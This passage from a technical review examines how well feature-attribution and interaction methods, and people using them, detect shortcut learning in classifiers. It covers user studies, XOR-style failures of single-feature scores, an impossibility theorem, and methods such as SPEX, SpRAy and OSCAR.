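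*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, which starts with a concept the user chooses, such as hospital tags. TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal representations that separates images with the concept from other images, then measures how the score for a class changes when the representation moves in that direction.

| What participants saw | Normal classifier, uninformed | Normal classifier, informed | Faulty classifier, uninformed | Faulty classifier, informed |
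|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The figures are median ratings. None of the explanations led uninformed participants to reject the faulty classifier, and among informed participants only TCAV did.

The explanations did have some effect on uninformed participants. Their median rating of the faulty classifier was 3 with any explanation and 4 without one, a difference that Adebayo and colleagues found statistically significant. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they also rated the faulty classifier one point below the normal one. Informed participants showed the same gap with TCAV, but their rating of the faulty classifier was 2, which counts as a rejection, because they also rated the normal classifier lower. Participants shown influential examples gave a 3 in every case, which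 suggests general doubt more than an ability to tell the two classifiers apart.

TCAV worked best for informed participants, which makes sense because someone has to supply a concept before TCAV can test it. In a separate analysis, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when these were among the tested concepts. The scores for other concepts, such as parts of the hand, gave no sign of a problem. TCAV also struggled to detect reliance on blur, even when blur was one of the tested concepts. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a concept can be spread over a whole image, so in principle an artifact doesn't need a clear location for TCAV to detect it.

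In the original TCAV paper, 50 crowd workers looked at saliency maps for pictures with captions in them and judged whether the network relied more on the picture or the caption. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Deployment ratings measure discovery only indirectly. A participant may give a 2 without having identified the artifact, or a 4 despite having identified it. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler et al., 2022) reports that participants in its pilot studies called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

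### Explanations against a plain grid of images

Sixt and colleagues therefore asked people directly which features a network used. They generated pictures of two kinds of imaginary animal made of blocks, which differed in leg position. They also made colour and block shape correlate with the kind of animal, and the trained network used both. Background colour and posture were irrelevant. In a preregistered study, 240 people judged whether each of these five features was relevant to the network, and 192 remained after exclusions.

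One group saw automatically discovered concepts, which highlight regions that a component of the network responds to. Another saw counterfactuals, altered versions of a picture that move the network towards one answer or the other. The comparison group saw only a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how certain the network was about each, with no explanations.

| What participants saw | All five features (%) | Leg position (%) | Colour (%) | Background (%) |
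|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid sorted by the network's output | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 |
| Automatically discovered concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 |

The figures are the share of correct answers, and guessing would give 50%. Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid overall. They made the colour bias easier to find, but they also slightly changed the background, which led some participants to think the background mattered.

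The automatic concepts did far worse than guessing. They highlighted the whole animal, so participants couldn't tell whether its colour, shape or posture was responsible. Sixt and colleagues didn't test ordinary heatmaps, but these would have the same problem because they also mark parts of the image. The result for automatic concepts differs from TCAV's result in the study of 200 people, probably because a TCAV user names each concept before testing it.

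The colour bias was probabilistic, as many real artifacts are, and some people missed it because they expected a relevant feature to fit every picture. One participant reasoned that colour couldn't matter because both kinds of animal came in blue. Even this study gave participants a list of possible features, so nobody had to think of colour unprompted.

### Finding planted words

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran the closest study for text, a small one with nine graduate students in machine learning and language processing. The researchers planted three kinds of artifact in film reviews. In one version, positive reviews contained one of six neutral adjectives, and in another, one of six common first names. In the third, male pronouns appeared in positive reviews and female pronouns in negative ones. In the test reviews, these words no longer predicted the label.

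Each student worked through three tasks, each with a different explanation method and a different kind of artifact. Each task showed ten reviews that the model had misclassified, with explanations. Students could also type in their own text to see how the model responded. The hybrid method, training-feature attribution, highlights words inside influential training examples.

| Method | Artifact identified (%) | Inputs tried | Minutes spent |
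|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples | 3.7 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Hybrid method | 47.0 | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Students who saw only influential examples mostly gave up early, since they had to read whole reviews without knowing what made them influential. That result is plausible despite the small sample. The difference between 31.6% and 47.0% is much less certain with nine people, and those who used the hybrid method also spent more time and tried more inputs. The highlights may have given them better ideas to test, but the testing must have helped too.

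The students also knew more than a developer normally would. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had told them that an artifact was a correlation between sentiment and the presence or absence of specific words. They still had to find the words, but they had no reason to consider word order, review length or a combination of words. Even with this help and the best method, they missed the artifact more than half the time.

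### Noticing a fault and acting on it

Medical staff may follow a model's advice even when they can see that it relies on irrelevant information. The Hospitalist describes a randomised study in which hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states received AI predictions about patients, and 226 of them also received explanations. Some of the models were systematically biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but did not help the clinicians recover from the drop in accuracy caused by the biased models. The clinicians were diagnosing patients rather than inspecting a model, which makes this a harder test than the wolf study but closer to how explanations would be used in a hospital.

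Recent user studies of shortcuts have mostly given participants more guidance. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students read a description of the task and then marked which of a model's visual concepts were spurious, so they knew what kind of fault to look for. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 crowd workers rated how well automatically written reports on image classifiers reflected the presence or absence of a planted gender bias, so they already knew which bias was at issue. Neither study tests whether people would think of an unexpected artifact by themselves. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) uses language models for this step, which revealed that a classifier was using laughter to recognise applause.

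## Why do scores for single features miss shortcuts made of feature combinations?

In most of the user studies, the artifact was something a person could point to, such as snow, a tag or a name. When a shortcut uses a combination of features, a heatmap can fail in three ways. It may give the features involved no score. It may highlight them without showing how they combine. Or it may have nothing to highlight because no single feature contains the cue, which is a relation such as word overlap, word order or blur.

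Scores for single features miss these shortcuts partly because there are too few scores. A text with ten words gets ten scores, but the model can give a different output for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of those words. Ten scores can represent all of these outputs only if the words contribute independently.

### Scores for the two-word table

Take a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two words, A and B, is present. If x₁ and x₂ are 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the formula

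f = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

gives the right output for all four cases. The last term is the interaction, the part of the response to both words that isn't the sum of the responses to each. Now consider a text that contains both words, so that the output is 0.

Shapley values average each word's effect over the orders in which the words can be added, starting with neither present. Adding A first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its average effect is 0. The same is true of B. Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) also gives both words a score of 0. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − 2x₂, which falls steadily from 1 to −1 along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so it averages 0.

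The output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so completeness requires the two words' scores to add up to 0. The words play identical roles, so their scores must be equal, which means both are 0. Yet removing either word would change the model's answer.

LIME fits a linear formula to the outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0. If all four masked copies count equally, the best fit is a constant 1/2 and both slopes are 0. If LIME instead gives a weight of 1 to the full text, 1/2 to each copy with one word hidden, and 1/4 to the copy with both hidden, each slope is −1/3, so both words now count as evidence against label 1. But the fitted formula, 8/9 − x₁/3 − x₂/3, predicts 0.89 for a text with neither word, where the true output is 0. Its R², the share of the weighted variation in the outputs that it explains, is only 0.20. A developer who checks the fit would notice the problem here, but in a long review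 the formula might fit the effects of the other words well enough to hide it.

The gradient at (1, 1) is (−1, −1), so it marks both words. However, the derivative for A is −1 when B is present and 1 when B is absent, so its average over the four cases is 0. The gradient also depends on the model's behavior between 0 and 1, and no real text has these input values. The formula sin²(π(x₁ + x₂)/2) gives the same four outputs, but its gradient is zero in every case. Two models can give the same output for every text and have very different gradients.

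Collecting more heatmaps may mislead a developer further. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give A the full score of 1 in a text with A alone, and likewise for B. The developer would conclude that each word signals label 1, and would see no sign of either word's influence in texts that contain both. As noted earlier, counting single words in the training data doesn't reveal the rule either.

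Both words get nonzero scores if the baseline is changed to (½, ½). Integrated gradients then gives each word −1/4 in the two cases with label 0 and 1/4 in the two cases with label 1. Shapley values are the same if the four cases are used as the reference set. These scores correctly give both words equal importance in every case, but the developer still has to work out how the model uses them.

### Different rules with the same scores

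Suppose a second model outputs 1 only if both words are present, f = x₁x₂, and a third adds 0.5 for each word, f = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. For a text with both words, each model outputs 1 and integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5), so the scores don't show whether a model uses the combination or adds the words' separate effects.

The general formula explains why. For two words that are present or absent, the outputs of any model fit

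f = c + ax₁ + bx₂ + dx₁x₂.

For a text with both words, Shapley values and integrated gradients of this formula, taken from a zero baseline, give A a score of a + d/2, which is the word's own effect plus half of the interaction. The score doesn't show how much came from each. The table gives each word's score for four rules, with the same proximity weights for LIME as before.

| Rule | Output with both words | Output after removing one | Gradient | Integrated gradients and Shapley | LIME, equal weights | LIME, proximity weights |
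|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one word: x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Both words needed: x₁x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Either word enough: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Half a point each: 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The gradient and LIME with proximity weights do give each rule a different number, but a developer couldn't infer the rule from that number. For instance, a gradient of 1 for each word could also come from a model that just adds x₁ and x₂.

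Scores for single words can mislead when a sentence contains negation. Suppose a sentiment classifier's logit is 0 with neither word present, 2 for "good" alone, −0.5 for "not" alone and −1 for "not good". The interaction between the two words is −2.5, and their Shapley values in "not good" are 0.75 for "good" and −1.75 for "not". A heatmap of these values would show "good" as evidence for a positive review. But deleting "good" raises the logit from −1 to −0.5, so in this context the word counts against a positive review.

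### Cues that no single feature contains

A word-overlap shortcut depends on all the matching words together. For example, a model might answer "entailment" only if all ten words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. If its output is the product of 20 features, one for each hypothesis word and one for its match in the premise, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each feature a score of 1/20. The heatmap would be evenly pale across both sentences, which a reader could easily mistake for a sign that the model read them carefully.

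A heatmap can't show word order either, which mattered for the planted ordered pairs. Blur is similarly hard to show because it is a relation between neighbouring pixels. A sharp edge might have brightness values of 0.2 and 0.8 where a blurred one has 0.45 and 0.55, but any of those values could occur in either kind of image. This may be why the heatmaps in the hospital-tag study marked tags much more reliably than blurred backgrounds.

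Bastings and colleagues planted only shortcuts based on particular words, because token scores suit these better than shortcuts based on overlap or grammar. They doubted that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights.

### An impossibility theorem

Dividing the credit among features in a cleverer way may not solve the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for a large family of methods that share two properties. The limit applies even to models without interactions.

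- A method is complete, as before, if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Here that is f(x) − E f(X), where E f(X) is the average output on inputs X drawn from a baseline distribution.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Integrated gradients usually uses a single point as the baseline distribution, while SHAP usually uses the training data.

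The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value while the others stay fixed. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the output doesn't change and that it changes noticeably, and must choose between them using only the scores for that input. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly choosing the second. Bilodeau and colleagues define both by the worst case over all the models that fit the hypothesis. For any complete and linear method and any decision rule,

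specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin already achieves 50% for both, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better than guessing.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline distribution must include nearby values outside the range of ±δ. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave in either of the two ways near the input and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

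The proof constructs two models that the scores can't separate.

1. Take a model that depends on one feature only. Linearity and completeness then fix that feature's score at f(x) − E f(X), and all the other scores at zero.
2. Within ±δ of the current value, give the model whatever behaviour one hypothesis describes.
3. Outside that range, bend the function up or down until its average over the baseline makes the score equal to any number you like.
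4. Do the same for the other hypothesis and choose the same number.

For example, suppose the feature is the brightness of a watermark pixel, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. One model outputs 3 at every brightness. Another outputs 3 at brightness 0 and at brightness 1, but its output rises from 2 to 4 between 0.9 and 1.1. Both get a score of 0, although small changes in brightness near 1 affect the second model's output and not the first's. A third model outputs 3 from 0.9 to 1.1 but 0 at the baseline. It gets a score of 3, although small changes near 1 don't affect its output either.

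Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem directly to spurious features. A developer can't conclude from a score of zero that a model ignores a watermark on an X-ray, or from a high score that the model is sensitive to it. The developer could find out by running the model often enough with the watermark changed.

"No better than guessing" is a worst-case guarantee, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the scores are useless for typical networks. Another result suggests that the problem isn't confined to contrived models. For the simple formulas axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution and the baseline meets some conditions, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the true direction of change between 25% and 50% of the time.

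Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and moved single features by up to 10% of their range to test whether scores could identify the features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all methods were close to guessing on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, so a method that did poorly on them might still find a watermark made of hundreds of pixels.

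The theorem doesn't cover every case. In linear models, most methods give the right answer, and for a sufficiently small change, the gradient is reliable by definition. The theorem doesn't apply to LIME with its usual settings, which isn't complete, or to comparisons of scores across many inputs. It also assumes continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features only if they take more than a few values, which excludes features that record only whether a word is present.

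It also doesn't explain the zeros in the two-word table. In the watermark example, each model depends on one feature, so the score correctly gives the effect of resetting that feature to its baseline. In the two-word model, resetting either word changes the output by 1, but the score is still 0. So when features interact, a complete and linear score can't be relied on even for the effect of resetting a single feature.

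*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning they carry largely the same information. The core of the proof assumes only that some equally good models rank the features differently. This matters if a developer wants to know which of two overlapping cues a model will learn from a dataset, but the result doesn't cover how two cues combine.

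### Images with two shapes

The *XAI-TRIS* benchmark of Clark et al. tests explanations on an image version of the two-word table. Its 64 × 64 images contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, on a noisy background. Each of its four tasks has 40,000 images.

- In the linear task, one class has a T near the top left and the other has an L near the bottom right.
- The multiplicative task uses the same shapes and places, but the shapes scale the background instead of being added to it.
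- In the rigid task, the T or L can be anywhere in the image and can be rotated by quarter turns.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each lighter or darker than the background. If both are lighter or both are darker, the image belongs to one class. If they differ, it belongs to the other.

The four cases of the XOR task are equally common, so the brightness of one shape alone does not predict the class. The backgrounds are random noise, photographs, or smoothed noise, which creates suppressors. Clark et al. trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. The linear model could do no better than chance on the nonlinear tasks, while both networks reached at least 99.9% accuracy on XOR.

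They then used 16 methods to explain correct predictions and compared the heatmaps with the pixels of the shapes. They measured the share of importance on the shapes and how far the importance lay from them, using measures similar to those in the brain-scan test of PatternLocal. They also counted how many of the top-ranked pixels belong to the shapes. For comparison, they scored two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself in the same way.

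No method was best throughout, and performance varied more on the nonlinear tasks than on the linear one. With smoothed noise, a simple edge detector beat nearly every method on both the rigid and the XOR tasks. Networks that classified equally well could have very different heatmaps. LIME failed on all the tasks but did better with 8 × 8 images, so the number of pixels was probably more of a problem than the combination of shapes. Clark et al. acknowledge that the rigid results need some caution, because they had to make the shapes unusually conspicuous before the networks could learn that task.

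PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate the input pattern each neuron responds to, performed best on XOR. Clark et al. explain that these methods tend to mark the shapes of both classes wherever they might appear, which happens to be correct when every image contains both.

The XOR task is also easier for explanation methods than the two-word table. The shapes are lighter or darker rather than present or absent, so the zero baseline lies halfway between the two states, and an idealised model's feature scores don't cancel. More importantly, the ideal heatmap marks both shapes in every image of both classes, so a method could get a perfect score without showing that the classes differ in whether the shapes match.

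Later benchmarks have mostly kept this standard. When Gjølbye and colleagues repeated the XOR task to test PatternLocal, they also measured whether importance fell on the shapes. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) includes tabular data with interactions, but it defines the correct answer as the gradient of the true formula multiplied by the input, which is still one number per feature.

### Tests on logical rules

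Two studies from 2025 used logic tasks instead of images. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) trained small convolutional networks and transformers on labels defined by AND, OR and XOR rules, and included inputs irrelevant to the label. They counted a method as failing on an example if it scored any input needed for the answer below the highest-scoring irrelevant one.

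Schwenke and Atzmueller considered only networks with 100% accuracy, so an error in the explanation couldn't just reflect an error in the model. Integrated gradients, the most successful of the 14 methods on this measure, still failed on about 26% of examples when both labels counted equally. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP based on LIME's regression, failed on 45% and attention on 48%. Every method performed poorly when the rules included XOR. They conclude that a simple explanation of an XOR rule with n inputs needs scores for groups of n inputs.

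*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) defines importance more precisely, as responsibility. A variable's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before this one alone decides the result. If the rule is "A or B" and both are true, changing A matters only after B has become false, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. If the rule is "exactly one of A and B" and both are true, changing either one changes the result, so each has a responsibility of 1, although Shapley values from a zero baseline give both 0.

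The table shows how accurately each method identified the most responsible variables in non-monotonic formulas, where making a variable true can turn the result from true to false.

| Method | Three variables (%) | Ten variables (%) |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 75 | 38 |
| Shapley values | 40 | 15 |
| DeepLift | 25 | 12 |
| Gradient saliency | 23 | 24 |
| Kernel SHAP | 3 | 0.4 |
| Gradient times input | 0.2 | 0 |

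DeepLift compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input. Kernel SHAP estimates the same quantity as Shapley values, and the large gap between them suggests that small estimation errors often changed the ranking. B-ReX had an advantage because it is the study's own method and was designed to estimate responsibility. Still, it shows that better scores for single features are possible. It can identify the variables in an "exactly one" rule more often than the alternatives, but you can't read the rule from its scores.

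### Do networks learn such combinations?

One good reason to think these examples exaggerate the practical problem is that the L2 norm of the gradient ranked both words of a planted pair near the top in BERT. The gradient of the two-word formula suggests why, since its size is 1 for each word in all four cases and only its sign changes. A developer who knows which words to examine has at least a starting point, even if the heatmap doesn't reveal the rule.

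The other is that networks may rarely learn a pure two-word pattern if a simpler cue is available. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme preference for simple cues. Its artificial data contain several cues, each of which predicts the label perfectly. One has a linear relation to the label, and the others are more complex, with values that fall into bands alternating between the two labels. A convolutional network's AUROC fell to 0.50, the same as guessing, when the linear cue was randomised, but stayed at 1.00 when all the complex cues were randomised.

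In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. If a single linear direction separates the classes, the network depends mainly on that direction, no matter how many complex features the data also contain. Hermann and colleagues cite a case in which networks depended more on a linear cue than on a more reliable nonlinear one.

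A network that can compute feature combinations won't necessarily rely on them. In one experiment, Hermann and colleagues gave networks one cue that was right 90% of the time and another that was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times larger in the input. Deeper networks relied more on the larger, less reliable cue. Networks with nonlinear units were also more biased towards an easy cue than linear networks.

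Schwenke and Atzmueller argue that XOR is rare in real images and text because a class of objects is usually one of many possible sets of parts that occur together, and one part seldom rules out another. This seems reasonable for images, though they offer no measurements. It is less convincing for text, where negation regularly reverses the effect of another word, as in "not bad". Ratings such as "3 out of 10" also depend on several words, although each word is needed and none cancels another. For such cues, a heatmap is more likely to highlight the right words without showing how they combine than to miss them altogether.

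Networks don't always prefer linear cues. They learn feature combinations well when nothing simpler works, as the XOR tests show. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) identifies exactly which features two-layer networks learn from XOR-like data and shows that their bias towards simple features grows stronger late in training. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024), a network learned a nonlinear cue instead of a perfect linear one when the linear cue lay in an input direction that the network's architecture was poorly suited to use.

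The amount of data also affects which rule a model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, counting the bits needed to state a rule plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes. A complex rule takes more bits to state but may save bits on every example. Suppose a single word predicts the label 90% of the time and a two-word rule predicts it perfectly. Correcting the single-word rule takes about 0.47 bits per example, so if the two-word rule takes 200 more bits to state, it becomes the shorter description after about 430 examples.

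Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor. They describe this mainly as a move away from spurious shortcuts, but the calculation doesn't require the complex feature to be the right one. With enough data, a network could also learn an accidental combination of words that predicts the labels slightly better than any single word. Balancing a dataset until no single word predicts the label may also make a network more likely to learn such combinations, because it removes the simpler cues the network would otherwise use.

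## Which methods can detect a shortcut made of several features?

To find out how a model combines two words, a developer can score the pair as well as each word. Write f(1, 1) for the output when both words are present, f(1, 0) and f(0, 1) for the outputs when only one is, and f(0, 0) for the output with neither. The second difference is

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

It measures how much the effect of adding one word changes when the other word is already there. If the words contribute independently, it is zero.

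For the model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two words is present, the second difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, even though integrated gradients and Shapley values give both words a score of 0 in a text that contains both. The second difference also has a different value for each of the four rules compared earlier.

| Rule | Effect of adding a word on its own | Effect of adding it when the other is present | Second difference |
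|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one word | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Both words needed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either word enough | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Half a point each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

### From two words to two hundred

In a longer text, the second difference for a pair depends on which other words are present. The Shapley interaction index averages it over every set S of the other words. If v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present, the index for words i and j is

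Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)].

With only two words there is nothing to average, and the index is the second difference itself.

Integrated Hessians gets its pair scores from derivatives instead. It applies integrated gradients twice, first to the model's output and then to the score of word i, to see how much word j contributed to that score. For two different words and a baseline x′, the result is

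(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ.

In the "exactly one" model, the second derivative is −2 everywhere and αβ averages 1/4, so the interaction adds −1/2 to each word's score. Each word also gets 1/2 for its own effect, so the total is zero, the same score that integrated gradients gives. But many networks consist of straight pieces, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The user has to replace the sharp corners with smooth curves before the method will work.

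The larger problem is the number of pairs. A text of 200 tokens has 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples. Even the simplest pair score, which hides each pair once with the rest of the text unchanged, takes 20,101 runs of the model: one for the full text, 200 with one token hidden and 19,900 with two. Averaging over sets of other tokens takes far more runs.

Pairwise scores can also miss a shortcut. Suppose the label is 1 when an odd number of three words A, B and C are present. The second difference for A and B is −2 if C is absent and 2 if C is present. The Shapley interaction index averages these two values, so it is exactly 0 for every pair. Integrated Hessians gives −1/18, which would be easy to overlook. Only a score for the whole triple reveals the rule, and averaged triple scores would miss a four-word version in the same way.

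Interaction scores, like single-word scores, can't show that B matters in a text that contains A but not B, because there is no B to remove. A developer has to compute them for a text that contains both words to see the interaction.

### Searching for a few large interactions

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids scoring every combination by assuming that only a few matter. It writes the model's output on masked copies of a text as a sum of parity terms, one for each group of words. The term for a group T is F(T) if the copy keeps an even number of the group's words and −F(T) if it keeps an odd number. The "exactly one" rule then has only two terms, a constant of 1/2 and a term for the pair with F(T) = −1/2. The three-word rule also has two terms, with F(T) = −1/2 for the triple.

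SPEX looks for the large terms as follows.

1. Choose masks so that the many possible terms collapse into a limited number of sums. If only a few terms are large, many of the sums will contain just one of them.
2. Repeat with certain words switched from kept to hidden or the reverse. A term changes sign if an odd number of its words were switched, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the group. The switches follow an error-correcting code, like those that protect messages on a noisy line, so a few misleading outputs do little harm.
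3. Subtract the terms found so far from the other sums, which may leave another large term on its own, and repeat.

For an input of 100 features, SPEX takes about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five features, even though there are over 75 million groups of exactly five. Kang and colleagues report that SPEX can handle about 1,000 features, while earlier interaction methods stop at around 20.

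In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX identified the double negative as a pair. On long inputs, its formula predicted the outputs for randomly masked copies up to 20% more faithfully than single-feature methods. The tests used a small BERT-like classifier for film reviews and Llama-3.2 with 3 billion parameters for questions about longer texts. In one of the question sets, people had marked the sentences needed for the answer, and the interactions that SPEX found agreed with their choices.

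Twenty thousand runs to explain one prediction is still a lot for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold. It uses the fact that when several features matter together, smaller groups of them usually matter too. If three words interact, for example, pairs of those words tend to interact as well. For the strongest interactions in the paper's sentiment and image-captioning examples, over 80% of the groups obtained by dropping one feature were also among the strongest. ProxySPEX therefore runs the model on randomly masked inputs, trains boosted decision trees to imitate it, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

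ProxySPEX's explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those from a linear formula with one score per feature. The linear formula stopped improving as the number of masks grew, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. With the same limited number of masks, SPEX often did no better than the linear formula.

The assumption behind this saving fails for a pure "exactly one" rule, because the pair term is large but the single-word terms are zero. A decision tree splits on one word at a time, and masked copies with A have the same average output as copies without it, so splitting on A does not improve the tree's fit. ProxySPEX could therefore miss the pattern that SPEX describes most briefly. Butler and colleagues tested their choice of trees on artificial functions, but these were built from nested interactions, which satisfy the assumption. The problem should be smaller for real negation,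 since "not" and "good" also have effects of their own.

Both methods can find combinations of features that nobody has proposed. However, their main tests used datasets without a planted shortcut, so they measured how well the scores predict a model's outputs, not whether a developer would recover a known rule. The scores also describe only one text at a time, and a strong interaction may reflect normal English, as in "never fails", rather than a shortcut.

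ProxySPEX can also treat training examples as features. On a set of small photographs, it found training images that helped a prediction more together than separately, and others that largely duplicated each other. This is one way to look for joint effects that a ranked list of influential examples leaves out.

### Grouping thousands of heatmaps

Comparing many heatmaps may reveal a pattern that is invisible in a single one. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the padded borders of the aeroplane pictures this way, using spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), whose steps Delzer and Bender describe.

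1. Compute a heatmap for every image.
2. Measure the similarity of heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ as exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/2σ²), and link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours.
3. Use these links to reduce each heatmap to a short list of numbers, so that closely linked heatmaps get similar lists.
4. Plot the lists or run a clustering program on them, and look at the images in each cluster to work out what they have in common.

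In a simple demonstration, half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset were red and all the other digits were white. SpRAy separated the zeros that the network recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape.

SpRAy can be used without knowing the artifact in advance, but a person has to interpret the clusters. Delzer and Bender tested it under harder conditions, with small networks trained on five image datasets, four of which had only 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version of a dataset, the cue had one value in 98% of one class and 2% of the other. In the asymmetric version, the shares were 50% and 2%. The follicle images kept their natural imbalance. The table gives the lowest share of correct labels in any group SpRAy produced.

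| Cue | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the background | 82% | 98% |
| Opacity of a watermark | 20% | no usable groups |
| Hospital's colour cast on tissue images | 73%, in one class only | 65% |
| Gender of the person | no usable groups | no usable groups |
| Size of an ovarian follicle | 63% (natural imbalance) | not applicable |

Delzer and Bender had to draw the clusters by hand on plots of the heatmaps to get even these results, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups. They also tried many settings, and doubted that someone who didn't already know the cue could have found the same groups.

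Gender is the closest this study comes to a combined cue. A network has to infer it from features such as hairstyle, beard, make-up and chin shape, none of which is conclusive alone. SpRAy's failure on gender is therefore discouraging, but the networks also relied on gender less than on the simpler cues, and only ten images in a class broke the pattern. Either of these could have made the groups hard to detect.

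Some of the unwanted clusters reflected regularities that nobody had planted. SpRAy grouped some tissue images by a black bar that appeared only in the healthy class, and grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender treated these regularities as distractions and didn't test whether the networks used them, but these clusters would have been good leads for a developer looking for unknown artifacts.

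Whether clustering heatmaps can reveal a two-part rule depends on how the heatmaps are computed. Suppose A and B are marks at fixed places in an image, and the label is 1 if exactly one is present. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline produce three groups of heatmaps: those with A highlighted, those with B highlighted, and those with nothing highlighted, which include both the images with two marks and the images with none. With signed gradients, the scores for A and B are (1, 1) if neither mark is present, (1, −1) with A alone, (−1, 1) with B alone and (−1, −1) with both, so clustering could separate all four cases. If the developer takes absolute values first, as many heatmap programs do, the four cases become identical. Delzer and Bender studied only one cue at a time, so their results don't test this.

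### When the developer can name an attribute

Some shortcuts depend on an attribute that networks can detect but people can't see, such as a patient's sex in a brain scan. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for such cases. It compares three networks: the one suspected of using the shortcut, one trained for the same task on data in which the attribute no longer predicts the label, and one trained to predict the attribute itself.

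OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks them by their average importance to each network, and combines the rankings over a whole test set. If the suspect network uses the attribute as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble the attribute network's more than the task alone would explain. OSCAR measures this with a partial correlation, which removes what both rankings share with the balanced network's ranking. If the suspect and attribute rankings correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at 0.5 with the balanced network's, the partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.47.

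Achara and colleagues report that, on face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, these correlations were stable across training runs and varied with how strongly the attribute was tied to the label in training. OSCAR also distinguished shortcuts confined to a few regions from those spread over the image. Weakening the regions it identified reduced the accuracy gap between groups.

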